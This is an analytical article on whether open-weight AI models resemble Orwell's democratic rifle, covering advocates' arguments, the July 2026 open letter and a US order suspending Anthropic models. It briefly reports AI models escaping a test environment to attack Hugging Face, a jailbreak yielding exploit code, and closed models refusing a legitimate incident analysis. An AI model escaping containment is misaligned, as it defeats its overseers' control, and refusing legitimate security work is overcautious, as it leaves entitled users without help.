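# Open-weight AI models as the citizen's rifle, and frontier compute as the decisive weapon

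## Orwell's rule about weapons and its use for AI

Orwell's rule is the claim that ages with an expensive dominant weapon tend to despotism, while ages with a cheap and simple one give common people a chance. The English writer George Orwell set it out in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay that the weekly *Tribune* published on 19 October 1945, ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. In recent years writers on technology have applied it to large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of them compare models that anyone can download and run without a company's permission to the rifle, a cheap weapon. Skeptics reply that the most capable AI comes from data centres that only a few firms and governments can pay for, which would make it more like an expensive weapon such as the battleship.

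### The argument of 1945

Orwell began by asking how difficult an atomic bomb is to manufacture, a question he thought the newspapers had neglected. While the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that once physicists split the atom, a devastating weapon would be within almost everyone's reach. Orwell wrote that if they had been right, the state would have had much less power over the individual. But President Truman's remarks suggested that a bomb was very expensive and took an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage.

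Orwell then extended the point to weapons in general. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical weapons", and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades "inherently democratic" ones. He argued that a complex weapon strengthens those who are already strong, while a simple one "gives claws to the weak", but only "so long as there is no answer to it".

Orwell's main example is the musket. Between the invention of the flintlock and that of the percussion cap, it was fairly efficient and simple enough to make almost anywhere. He credits this combination with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle that came next was more complicated, but scores of countries could still make it, and it was cheap, easy to smuggle and economical with ammunition. Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence,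 sometimes successfully. After the rifle, he thought, every military development favoured the state over the individual and the industrial country over the poor one. Five states could wage large-scale war in 1939, and only three could by 1945.

In these examples, the French rose against their own government, whereas the Moroccans and Tibetans fought foreign powers. A weapon can serve a small nation well without helping the people inside it. Governments also want AI models that no foreign supplier controls, but a government's having such a model does not protect citizens from that government.

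Historians dispute the rule, and Orwell had no doubt that people could find exceptions. He qualified it with "tend" and "a chance", so one free country with battleships does not refute it.

Orwell thought cheap weapons could be dangerous too. A bomb as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock "might well have plunged us back into barbarism", although it might instead have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He does not say which he thought more likely. The essay does not explain why a cheap rifle should help democracy when a cheap bomb might wreck civilisation, but a plausible reason is that one rifle does limited harm. Rifles gave power to people who acted in large numbers, and a state that fought with rifles needed many men to carry them. A bomb priced like a bicycle would have given power to any individual with a grudge. So a low price alone does not show whether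 a technology is more like the rifle or the cheap bomb.

As things stood, Orwell expected the costly bomb to leave two or three super-states that would never use it on one another but would use it to threaten everyone who could not retaliate. As a further caution, he noted that the radio, which people had expected to bring nations together, had instead insulated them from each other. Of all the inventions in the essay, the radio is the closest to a language model, since it deals in information.

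### Five conditions

Orwell states the rule in one sentence of the essay and otherwise relies on examples. To apply it to something other than a weapon of 1945, a reader has to infer which properties the examples share. The list below is one interpretation, written for the comparison with AI, and does not appear in the essay.

1. The weapon is cheap to hold and use. Orwell's rifle was cheap to buy and also "economical of ammunition", so the cost of each shot counts along with the price of the gun.
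2. Many places can make it. This was the great virtue of the musket, and the atomic bomb failed on it most plainly.
3. It is hard to take away. The support for this one is thinner. Orwell says that smugglers could move rifles easily and that even the poorest nation could get them "from one source or another", but he says little about keeping them from the police.
4. It is effective against the best the state has. The rule is about the *dominant* weapon. A kitchen knife is cheap, easy to make and hard to confiscate, and no army worries about it.
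5. There is no ready answer to it.

The last two are easy to confuse. A pirate radio station with a transmitter as strong as the state broadcaster's matches the best the state has. But if the police own a jammer, they have a ready answer to it, and nobody hears the station.

All five conditions are matters of degree. Orwell counted the breech-loading rifle as democratic even though it was harder to make than the musket. Failing one condition completely is more serious, because a weapon that everybody owns doesn't protect them if the state can neutralise it at will.

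### What a model is, and what makes it open

A language model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units joined by connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of those connections whenever the model makes a mistake. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and they determine its outputs. Weights are roughly like the sliders on a mixing desk, whose positions determine how the music sounds, except that the largest models have trillions of weights and engineers don't set them by hand.

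The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, it goes to computers that OpenAI controls, and the company can log the question, refuse to answer it or end the service. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. An open-weight model run on hardware the user controls is called a local model.

Fully open-source models go further than open-weight ones because their developers also publish the training data and code. In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma compare weights to a baked cake, from which nobody can recover all the ingredients and the exact method. The owner of an open-weight model can, for example, adapt it to legal drafting or strip out its refusals, but cannot rebuild it from scratch along different lines. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil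 Liberties Union (ACLU), considers a model fully open if any researcher could repeat the training and get more or less the same model. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose releases did much to make open weights respectable, fails this test because it withheld its training data, though it released its weights with detailed documentation and a permissive licence. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) quotes the institute's director, James Landay, who calls weights without the rest "open distribution".

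Any model has two costs. Training compute is the computation used to produce it, and inference compute is the computation used to run it, for instance each time somebody asks it to plan a holiday. In Orwell's terms, training compute is the cost of the factory and inference compute is the cost of ammunition. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, compares a model with low inference costs to a railway, which is very expensive to build and then fairly cheap to run. He adds that inference has been getting more expensive because newer models work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

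The comparison with firearms fits less well here. A competent gunsmith could make a first musket or another one, and the job was much the same. A model's weights can be copied with a download, but creating a new model of the same quality costs a fortune. Whether "many places can make it" is true of open-weight models therefore depends on whether copying counts as making, and people who disagree about the rifle comparison often disagree about this without saying so.

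### Tank or musket

*Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) applied Orwell's distinction to language models in August 2025. Stanley recalls that ChatGPT looked to him like a tank when it appeared in November 2022, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to build something like it. Less than three years later he was much less sure, because more organisations could build models, open models had a plausible route to the top tier, and developers had compressed models enough to do useful work on a person's own machine. He claims only that there are reasons to hope language models will be more like muskets.

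Stanley also wants protection from a slightly different threat. In his worst case, a handful of companies control the models that everyone uses to look things up and to write. They could filter what people learn, shut out customers they dislike, as credit card companies already do, and record every query. This scenario involves no armed force, and it could happen even if the technology stops improving. Governments are involved mostly through the companies, which he notes have a history of accommodating authoritarian rule.

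He gives policy a larger role than Orwell did. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to spread forbidden texts, which suggests that copiers favor democracy. But manufacturers can build in a marking system that links a printout to a particular device and even to its operator, which is an answer to the weapon in Orwell's sense. Broadcast television lends itself to despotism, but democracies have restrained it with independent control and competition rules.

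Stanley proposes watching three things to judge which way language models are tilting. One is whether training remains big science like the Manhattan Project or comes within reach of many groups. He was optimistic about this partly because he believed that larger training runs had stopped producing better models. That belief has not held up well. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more computing power in initial training was still improving models, as were techniques applied afterwards.

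He also watches whether people can run the models they want on local hardware, which would keep companies from censoring and spying. In a follow-up, *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025), he reports that by late 2024 a consumer laptop could run models as powerful as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost over $100 million to train. He doubts that most people would bother, since anyone can set up an email server but the great majority use Gmail or one of a few other services. Still, he values the possibility as an "escape valve" for those who need it.

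The last item is the health of open models and open research, which should keep any one company from monopolizing the models people want. Stanley emphasizes expertise because skilled researchers are among the scarcest things a developer needs, and central control becomes harder as their number grows and they spread to more places.

This list addresses only three of the five conditions. The scale of training and the health of research bear on whether many places can make a model, and local running bears on whether a model is cheap to hold and hard to take away. Nothing in the list measures whether a model in a citizen's hands can match what the state has, or whether the state can readily counter it. That hardly matters for Stanley's own worry about corporate gatekeepers, since a person who owns a decent model has already bypassed them. But it matters a great deal for Orwell's claim, which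 was about people who face an armed state.

### The rifle and the battleship

The best version of the advocates' case requires citizens only to download a model, not to build one, just as Orwell's poorer nations got rifles from wherever they could. After the download, the developer cannot raise the price, read the questions or switch the model off, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall weights once they are public. Users of closed models lack this security. Stanford HAI cites an order from the US Commerce Department that forced the AI company Anthropic to take two of its newest models offline, cutting off the people who relied on them. If AI becomes central to the economy, owning it may matter as much as owning land once did. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the possible difference between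 owning and not owning AI as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Some American advocates go further and invoke the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms.

The protection might even extend to people who never download a model. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by 25 companies and organisations, argues that competition from open-weight models prevents the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands. The Brookings commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate. Both support the rifle comparison less than they may seem to. Several of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or services to people who run open models, and the letter discusses customers and national competitiveness but not citizens under a hostile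 government.

Skeptics can accept nearly all of this and still deny that citizens have anything like a rifle. The rule concerns the dominant weapon, and they consider the dominant form of AI to be a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, with enough inference compute to run it in bulk. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the closed frontier. He adds that people who have such a model can use it but cannot improve on it. The next one has to come from a developer with a training budget, who may stop giving models away. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that developers in turn depend on cloud companies, because they need so much compute that even OpenAI and Anthropic had to secure partnerships with firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. The same institute's *Artificial Power* adds that the "bigger-is-better"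 approach to AI suits the large companies that control the compute and the data.

A state can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone, and NVIDIA's letter lists the US military among the institutions that already depend on open-source software. A soldier and a rebel each carried one musket, but a government can run thousands of copies of a model when a citizen runs one copy. It can also use a better closed model and connect both models to its files, cameras and police. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* goes further and predicts that AI will strengthen authoritarians through surveillance and by replacing human labour, which concentrates wealth. The skeptics' case does not depend on that forecast, only on the claim that expensive AI beats cheap AI when the two compete.

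How often a citizen's model has to compete with the state's depends on what the citizen uses it for. Stanley imagines reporters and residents using one to search masses of government records. That task has a fixed standard, because the model only has to be good enough to read the records, and a better model at the ministry does not make it any worse. Keeping the ministry's hackers out of a laptop is a contest. A model that was excellent last year may be useless against this year's, and the number of copies on each side also matters. Orwell's weapons were all for contests. Tasks with a fixed standard may provide a good argument for open weights, but it is not Orwell's argument, and it does not show that a citizen could hold out against a state using its full strength.

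## The case that open weights protect citizens

Advocates of open weights make at least four arguments, which require different things of the model. The ownership argument is that a downloaded model serves the person who runs it, whereas a hosted model serves the company that provides it. The exit argument is that users with an alternative can leave a supplier that abuses them. The plurality argument is that having many models stops any one controller from deciding what people know. The deterrence argument, which is the closest to Orwell's, is that capability in many hands makes repression harder. Ownership and exit require only that users not depend on a supplier, while deterrence requires a model that is still useful against the state's best models.

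### Ownership

In his essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts free yeomen with corporate serfs to make a claim about property. A yeoman was a small English farmer who worked his own land, while a serf worked a lord's land on the lord's terms. Alexander writes that an AI can truly belong to its user only if its weights are open. Otherwise, in his view, a company is temporarily letting people use it, under guidelines he finds increasingly restrictive.

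The argument's premises are that the provider of a hosted model controls what it does, and that the provider's interests sometimes differ from the user's. A user who downloads the weights takes over that control, so the model will serve the user even when the user and provider disagree.

An incident in July 2026 fits this well. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the job because of security concerns. The company then used open models that it could run itself. A rule against such requests may be sensible for most customers, but here it failed a legitimate user in an emergency. (The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the same episode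 in favour of open models but wrongly blames Anthropic's Claude for the attack.)

The premise most open to doubt is that downloading a model gives its owner full control over it. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way they can read open-source code line by line, a point the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) makes in *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (roughly, "The open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026). The owner can test and retrain the model but may never notice a slant that the developer left in it.

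People who run open models can also lose control of them through the surrounding software, which determines what a model can access, remember and act on. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, calls this software the harness. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) compares the situation with that of farmers who bought their tractors outright but were renters in practice because the manufacturer controlled the software. Someone who runs an open model inside a closed harness could end up in much the same position.

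The ownership argument does not depend on a citizen's model being as good as the state's. A yeoman needed only enough land to live on. If closed models became so much better that nobody would pay for work done with open ones, the owner of an open model would lose income, but to commercial rivals rather than to the state. Ownership offers less protection against force, however. A good title protected a farmer from a landlord much better than from a king who sent soldiers.

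Alexander thinks people could enter an age of advanced AI as independent yeomen without open weights, though the ways to do so would be fewer and harder. He doubts that open weights will last, but would let their defenders try to preserve them because the potential benefits are large.

### Exit

Ownership protects people who run their own model, and according to the exit argument, open weights also protect people who never do. The argument depends on the assumption that customers will leave a supplier that raises prices, spies or censors more than they will tolerate. An open-weight model gives them an alternative that the supplier cannot close down. The supplier therefore has a reason to treat all its customers better, including those who stay.

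Krikorian argues that what matters to people building on an AI model is "whether you could leave for a different one". He advises developers to keep an open model ready even if they mostly rely on a closed service, and to store their context, such as records of past work, in portable formats. Portability matters because a customer whose history is held entirely by one supplier will find it hard to leave, even if the replacement is free.

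Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* applies the argument to countries. It argues that open-weight models end the reliance on single suppliers that would let one government switch off another nation's AI capability overnight. Users saw an example of this risk in June 2026, when a US order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. This protection is for countries and does not extend to citizens facing their own government.

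An open-weight alternative has to come fairly close to the supplier's model, though not to anything the state has, because users can't credibly threaten to leave for something much worse. Being able to leave can still offer some protection from a government that works through companies. If officials ordered every hosted service in a country to block a topic, switching to another hosted service would achieve nothing, but a local model would still answer questions about it.

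The Cato Institute's argument from liberty partly addresses this danger. Cato considers restrictions on open models a greater risk at present than the models themselves, and argues that open models can help prevent a "top-down approach" in which government interferes with access to information or services. It says little about how such interference would work, and writes more about consumer choice, innovation and American competitiveness. Its argument is strongest when the government has to act through suppliers, because people can switch to another one, but switching doesn't protect a person the police target directly.

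### Plurality

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, has made the plurality argument for longer than most. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying in 2024 that open source would ensure "that power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he warned that overly concentrated control of it would lead to worse outcomes for everyone else. According to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, he called this a matter of "the balance of power" and wrote, "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence."

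These statements combine an argument about knowledge with an argument about power. The first addresses Stanley's worry that a handful of companies could filter what everyone learns. Open weights allow other people to build models with different slants, so no small group controls that filter. For this purpose, a model only has to be good enough that people are willing to ask it questions.

The number of independent developers, however, is what matters, not the number of copies. A million people who run the same model get the same omissions. Open weights help because others can retrain a model, and Cato mentions that users have different preferences about a model's output. But retraining takes some skill, and a population that sticks with the default version of one popular download gains little variety.

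The argument about power requires more of open models. If a superintelligence in one company's hands is dangerous because nobody could check it, a rival must be strong enough to do so, and a free model that is well behind would not be. Five closed developers of equal strength, however, might check one another without releasing anything. Zuckerberg's worry about the balance of power is therefore also a reason for competition policy, and it supports open weights only if they keep additional developers at or near the frontier.

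### Deterrence

The deterrence argument comes from the American debate about guns. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Pratt (2026) cited the Supreme Court's decision in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which describes an armed populace as "better able to resist tyranny". On this view, the Second Amendment both lets individuals defend themselves and ensures that power ultimately remains with the people.

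Applied to AI, the argument has four premises: governments repress people less when repression is harder or riskier, citizens with powerful tools can make it so, AI models are such tools, and open weights spread them. If all four are true, open weights deter repression.

Open Source Defense, a gun-rights group that also invests in start-ups, applies the Second Amendment to AI in its newsletter (*OSD 384*). People often defend freedom in technology with the First Amendment, because its protection of speech offers a familiar legal argument for keeping the government away. The group argues that the Second Amendment fits better as technology becomes more dangerous, and lists AI, drones, humanoid robots and biochemical research. It reads the amendment as embracing the idea that "dangerous technology should be decentralized", in the belief that the good this does will solve the bad. This argument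 withstands new evidence of danger better than an appeal to free speech does, because its supporters already accept that AI is dangerous. Whether the good outweighs the harm depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, and the group is confident about the outcome but offers little evidence for it.

The newsletter is mostly about companies. Open Source Defense objects that OpenAI and Anthropic are letting the government control their models, and it wants them to sue, using a little of the money they have raised. It claims rights to "create, sell, buy, and possess" AI, which would protect the maker of a closed model as well as the owner of a laptop. (Right-to-compute laws pursue a related aim through ordinary legislation.) Open Source Defense never mentions open weights, but a reader does in a comment below the piece. The reader argues that closed labs' enormous spending makes them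 vulnerable to official pressure, and contrasts them with open-weight models that people can run locally. The reader thinks advocates of encryption won their earlier fight with the government less because of their legal arguments than because nobody could stop the software.

The title of *The Right to Bear Technology* (Boyle, 2025), an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggests a similar case. Katherine Boyle points out that the Second Amendment is the only amendment that explicitly grants Americans a right to a specific technology. She writes that the First Amendment is "what we stand for" and the Second is "how we enforce it". She describes technology as force, and says Americans believe they have a right to use it for personal expression, leverage and, if necessary, force.

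Boyle goes on from there to discuss national defence rather than to argue for arming citizens with AI. She recalls that the Defense Department bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965, and that in 1960 the Lockheed Corporation employed six times as many people in Sunnyvale as Hewlett-Packard did. Lockheed's main product there was the Polaris, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. Boyle concludes that the technology industry has a lasting duty to build in service of the national interest, and does not mention open weights. Orwell would have grouped the Polaris with the atomic bomb, so the essay is a poor source for the claim that AI resembles a rifle.

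Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a version of decentralisation in which people can be safe without matching an attacker's strength. He calls it d/acc, where the "d" stands for defence and decentralisation, among other things. He wants people to build technologies that make defending easier than attacking. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, summarises his example of Switzerland, where mountains made it hard for small communities to attack one another and helped keep political power local.

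If AI gave citizens an advantage like that, they would not need parity with the state. But Buterin's approach is selective. He supports a security-focused open-source movement, and an attacker can also download a general-purpose model, so it doesn't favor the defender the way a mountain does. A person can accept d/acc and still oppose releasing a particular model.

Open Source Defense has itself given a reason to doubt that a cheap technology helps citizens more than governments. Its *OSD 334* argues that drones change little about individuals' capacity for random violence but are "transformative for government violence". The group thinks the effort it takes to start violence, a kind of activation energy, has always restrained governments. Drones lower that effort for the state. Organised resistance is different from random violence, so the example doesn't tell us how drones would affect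 a revolt. But it does show that the first premise of deterrence can weaken just as the others become true. The same technology may give citizens a new tool and make repression easier, so its net effect depends on which change is larger.

Deterrence requires something like parity. People with rifles didn't have to match an army gun for gun, but enough of them had to be dangerous enough to make a government hesitate. Open-weight models can deter a government only if they still have an effect after officials respond with better models, more copies and the police.

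Neither Open Source Defense nor Boyle explains how citizens could use a model in a way that a government would fear. Citizens who used one to break into a ministry's computers or hide from its surveillance would be competing against the ministry's own systems. A modest model could search leaked records for corruption, but such evidence hurts a government only if courts, voters or crowds act on it, so the deterrent would be the public rather than the model.

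Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that openness matters much to the danger of repression. In Anthropic's 27 July 2026 statement on open weights, he writes that his main fear is an authoritarian government with better models than the United States has. Such a government could gain permanent military superiority or severely repress its own people. He considers it irrelevant whether the government releases those models. The most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to China's army and security ministry.

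Amodei, who sells closed models, is writing about foreign governments, while Open Source Defense is worried about its own government. But his point applies to both, since any state can keep a better model than the public has.

### The open letter of July 2026

Amodei was responding to a dispute over *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter of 24 July 2026. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that Microsoft shepherded the letter, which he sees as an attempt to dissuade the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed almost as well as the leading American models. Three days before the letter, according to 虎嗅网, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent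 accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models and raised the prospect of sanctions. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that over 200 start-ups wrote to the administration on 22 July, warning that restrictions could create a monopoly among the AI giants.

The 25 original signatories of the July letter included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Another was the American Innovators Network, a lobby group led by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. Huxiu's writer noticed that both firms also signed separately. The list grew quickly, to 77 organisations in PPC Land's report on Anthropic's reply, 235 on 2 August according to Willison, and more than 270 by 3 August according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate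 Power Unquestioned*. Later signatories included Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

Most of the letter's ten paragraphs are about American leadership, access, competition and customer control, both in the first version and in the later one that NVIDIA and other companies signed. The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on open weights without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect competition to spread from model developers to sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They add that organisations can keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one provider.

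The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that a few closed models would be "single points of failure", and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models by examining them. They ask government for more compute for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no premature restrictions. They also defend distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) as a normal technique, but accept targeted legal remedies for unlawful uses.

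Three of the four arguments appear in the letter in commercial form. The owner is an organisation that wants to keep the value it creates, the supplier to escape is a software vendor, and plurality means a competitive market. The fourth argument, deterrence, is absent, and hackers are the only opponents whose capabilities the signatories want others to match. The words "citizen", "liberty", "privacy" and "surveillance" do not occur, and the government appears as a user of open-source software, an investor and a possible regulator. The signatories use "sovereignty" to mean control by the United States or by an institution.

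Industrial policy is a reasonable subject for a letter to Washington, but it limits what the letter can support. More than 270 signatures are good evidence that businesses want open weights to remain legal, but no evidence that those businesses think downloaded models would restrain a government. Andreessen Horowitz made a similar policy case in April. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, expect open-source tools to become the cornerstone of AI development by start-ups and researchers worldwide, and treat the contest to supply the best platform as a question of American leadership.

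Even Anthropic agrees with much of the commercial case for open weights. Amodei accepts that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denies ever having advocated a ban. But he disputes the safety claims, and he would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested before release.

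### Commercial interests and concentrated ownership

Axios points out that a company's business model is a fairly good guide to its position on open weights. NVIDIA sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model that needs them. Hindustan Times adds that many small builders need chips in far more places than a handful of closed labs do. Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving away its Llama models undercut closed rivals without hurting that business. Many start-ups depend on cheap Chinese models, and Huxiu's writer doubts that they could survive if they had to pay closed suppliers instead. Anthropic has interests too. Hindustan Times notes that the measures Amodei prefers, such as chip controls, mandatory testing and action against distillation, favour companies that already own the compute.

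Google and OpenAI are harder to explain this way, since both still depend on selling closed models. Fortune (2026) questioned whether such companies' support was genuine. OpenAI's position on distillation is awkward because it has accused DeepSeek of breaching its terms by distilling its models. Signing may have been an easy choice for these companies. They did not have to release anything, and they avoided the criticism that fell on Anthropic.

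A commercial motive does not make an argument wrong, but it does affect how long people can rely on the supply of new models, which ownership and exit both need. A company that releases models because doing so suits its business can stop when its business changes. In 2024 Zuckerberg openly gave a business reason for releasing Llama. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* includes his remark that "selling access to AI models isn’t our business model". Fortune noted the following year that he had left himself some flexibility on open source.

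Critics on the left object instead that wide use can coexist with concentrated ownership. Truthout, a progressive news site, foresees AI spreading into every workplace and public service while a few corporations keep the most powerful systems and the infrastructure. A person who downloads a model gets access to a corporate product but no say over the chips, data centres or cloud services that AI at scale depends on. The letter's signatories include NVIDIA, which leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead in cloud computing.

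Krikorian reports figures that fit this description, although he supports the letter. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 percent of the revenue. The figures show that heavy use of open models has not yet moved much of the industry's income to the people who make them. They don't prove that power is equally lopsided, because models that people can download for free naturally bring in less revenue, and low prices are one of the benefits that advocates promised.

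Truthout's objection is strong against the claim that open weights spread power across society, but weaker against ownership in Alexander's narrower sense. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop doesn't need a share in a data centre to keep a company from reading their questions or changing the rules. Truthout also acknowledges that researchers in poorer countries may gain some real independence from closed services and adapt models to local languages.

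Its most serious point is that government agencies can use the same weights to monitor and classify people, and they have records and specialists that individuals lack. Palantir, one of the first 25 signatories, sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. If open weights make its products cheaper or better, releasing them helps the police search their own files as well as giving citizens private assistants.

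## Who can take a model away from its users

A private assistant offers little protection if somebody else can switch it off. That risk depends mainly on whether the weights are on the provider's computers or the user's own. The table shows where a company or government can intervene between developer and user, for both a hosted model and a downloaded one.

| Stage | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
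|---|---|---|
| Training | A government restricts chips, or the developer runs out of money | The same |
| Release | The developer holds the model back, perhaps at a government's request | The developer stops publishing weights, or a government requires an export licence |
| Delivery | The provider or its cloud company closes accounts, for one customer or a whole country | The hosting site removes the file |
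| Use | The provider refuses a request, alters the model or withdraws it | Police seize the machine, or a law forbids the use |

Users have to connect to a hosted model every time they ask it a question, so anyone who can interrupt the connection can stop them from using it. Interrupting the connection doesn't stop them from using a model they have already downloaded, because it only has to be delivered once.

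### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave a small number of trusted partners access to it for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive under export controls, the rules that limit which technology foreigners may receive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg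 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes it as the first export control to target specific AI models.

The order did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Officials only had to send one letter to one company, and did not have to find any users.

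Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It later reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

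Kimi models are open-weight, so if Anthropic's tests are right, the government withdrew a hosted model over something people could already do with a downloadable one that the government could not withdraw. But Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and outsiders cannot compare it with the government's reasoning. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a legal analysis from July, notes that the order was an unpublished letter and that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the official journal for US regulations.

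Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again from 1 July, but Mythos 5 stayed restricted.

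By then Anthropic had changed the product by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company also promised the government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a significant amount of compute for testing and research. Customers had no say in any of this and could not keep the version they had signed up for on 9 June.

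The episode shows how quickly a government could disarm its own citizens if it wanted to. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the order named foreigners and the stated worry was national security, so this was not a case of a government disarming its own citizens. A government might not even need a standing rule. In November the Commerce Department formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had covered the weights of advanced closed models but, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), was never enforced. The June letter reportedly relied on other powers, according to The National Law Review's analysis. Anthropic itself thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute, and it does not think the government followed one here.

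Foreign customers had less reason to care about the motive. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that many more businesses, even American ones, began to discuss open models as a fallback.

### Staged access

Most people never had access to Claude Mythos Preview in the first place. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, so in April 2026 it adopted staged access, which means giving a model's strongest abilities only to selected organisations. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with roughly 50 organisations. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic added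 over 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

In June the company announced an expansion to about 150 more partners, each of which had to meet its security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) adds that the partners came from over 15 countries and reportedly included Samsung and NATO. Private individuals were not on the list and gain no power of their own, but the partners' work is a public service that may still benefit them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the first partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and a repaired browser protects everyone who uses it.

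At first Anthropic chose the partners while in contact with the government. After the June order, it needed official approval to readmit them. OpenAI was in a similar position when it introduced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and that OpenAI told the government who they were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that officials cleared customers one by one. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

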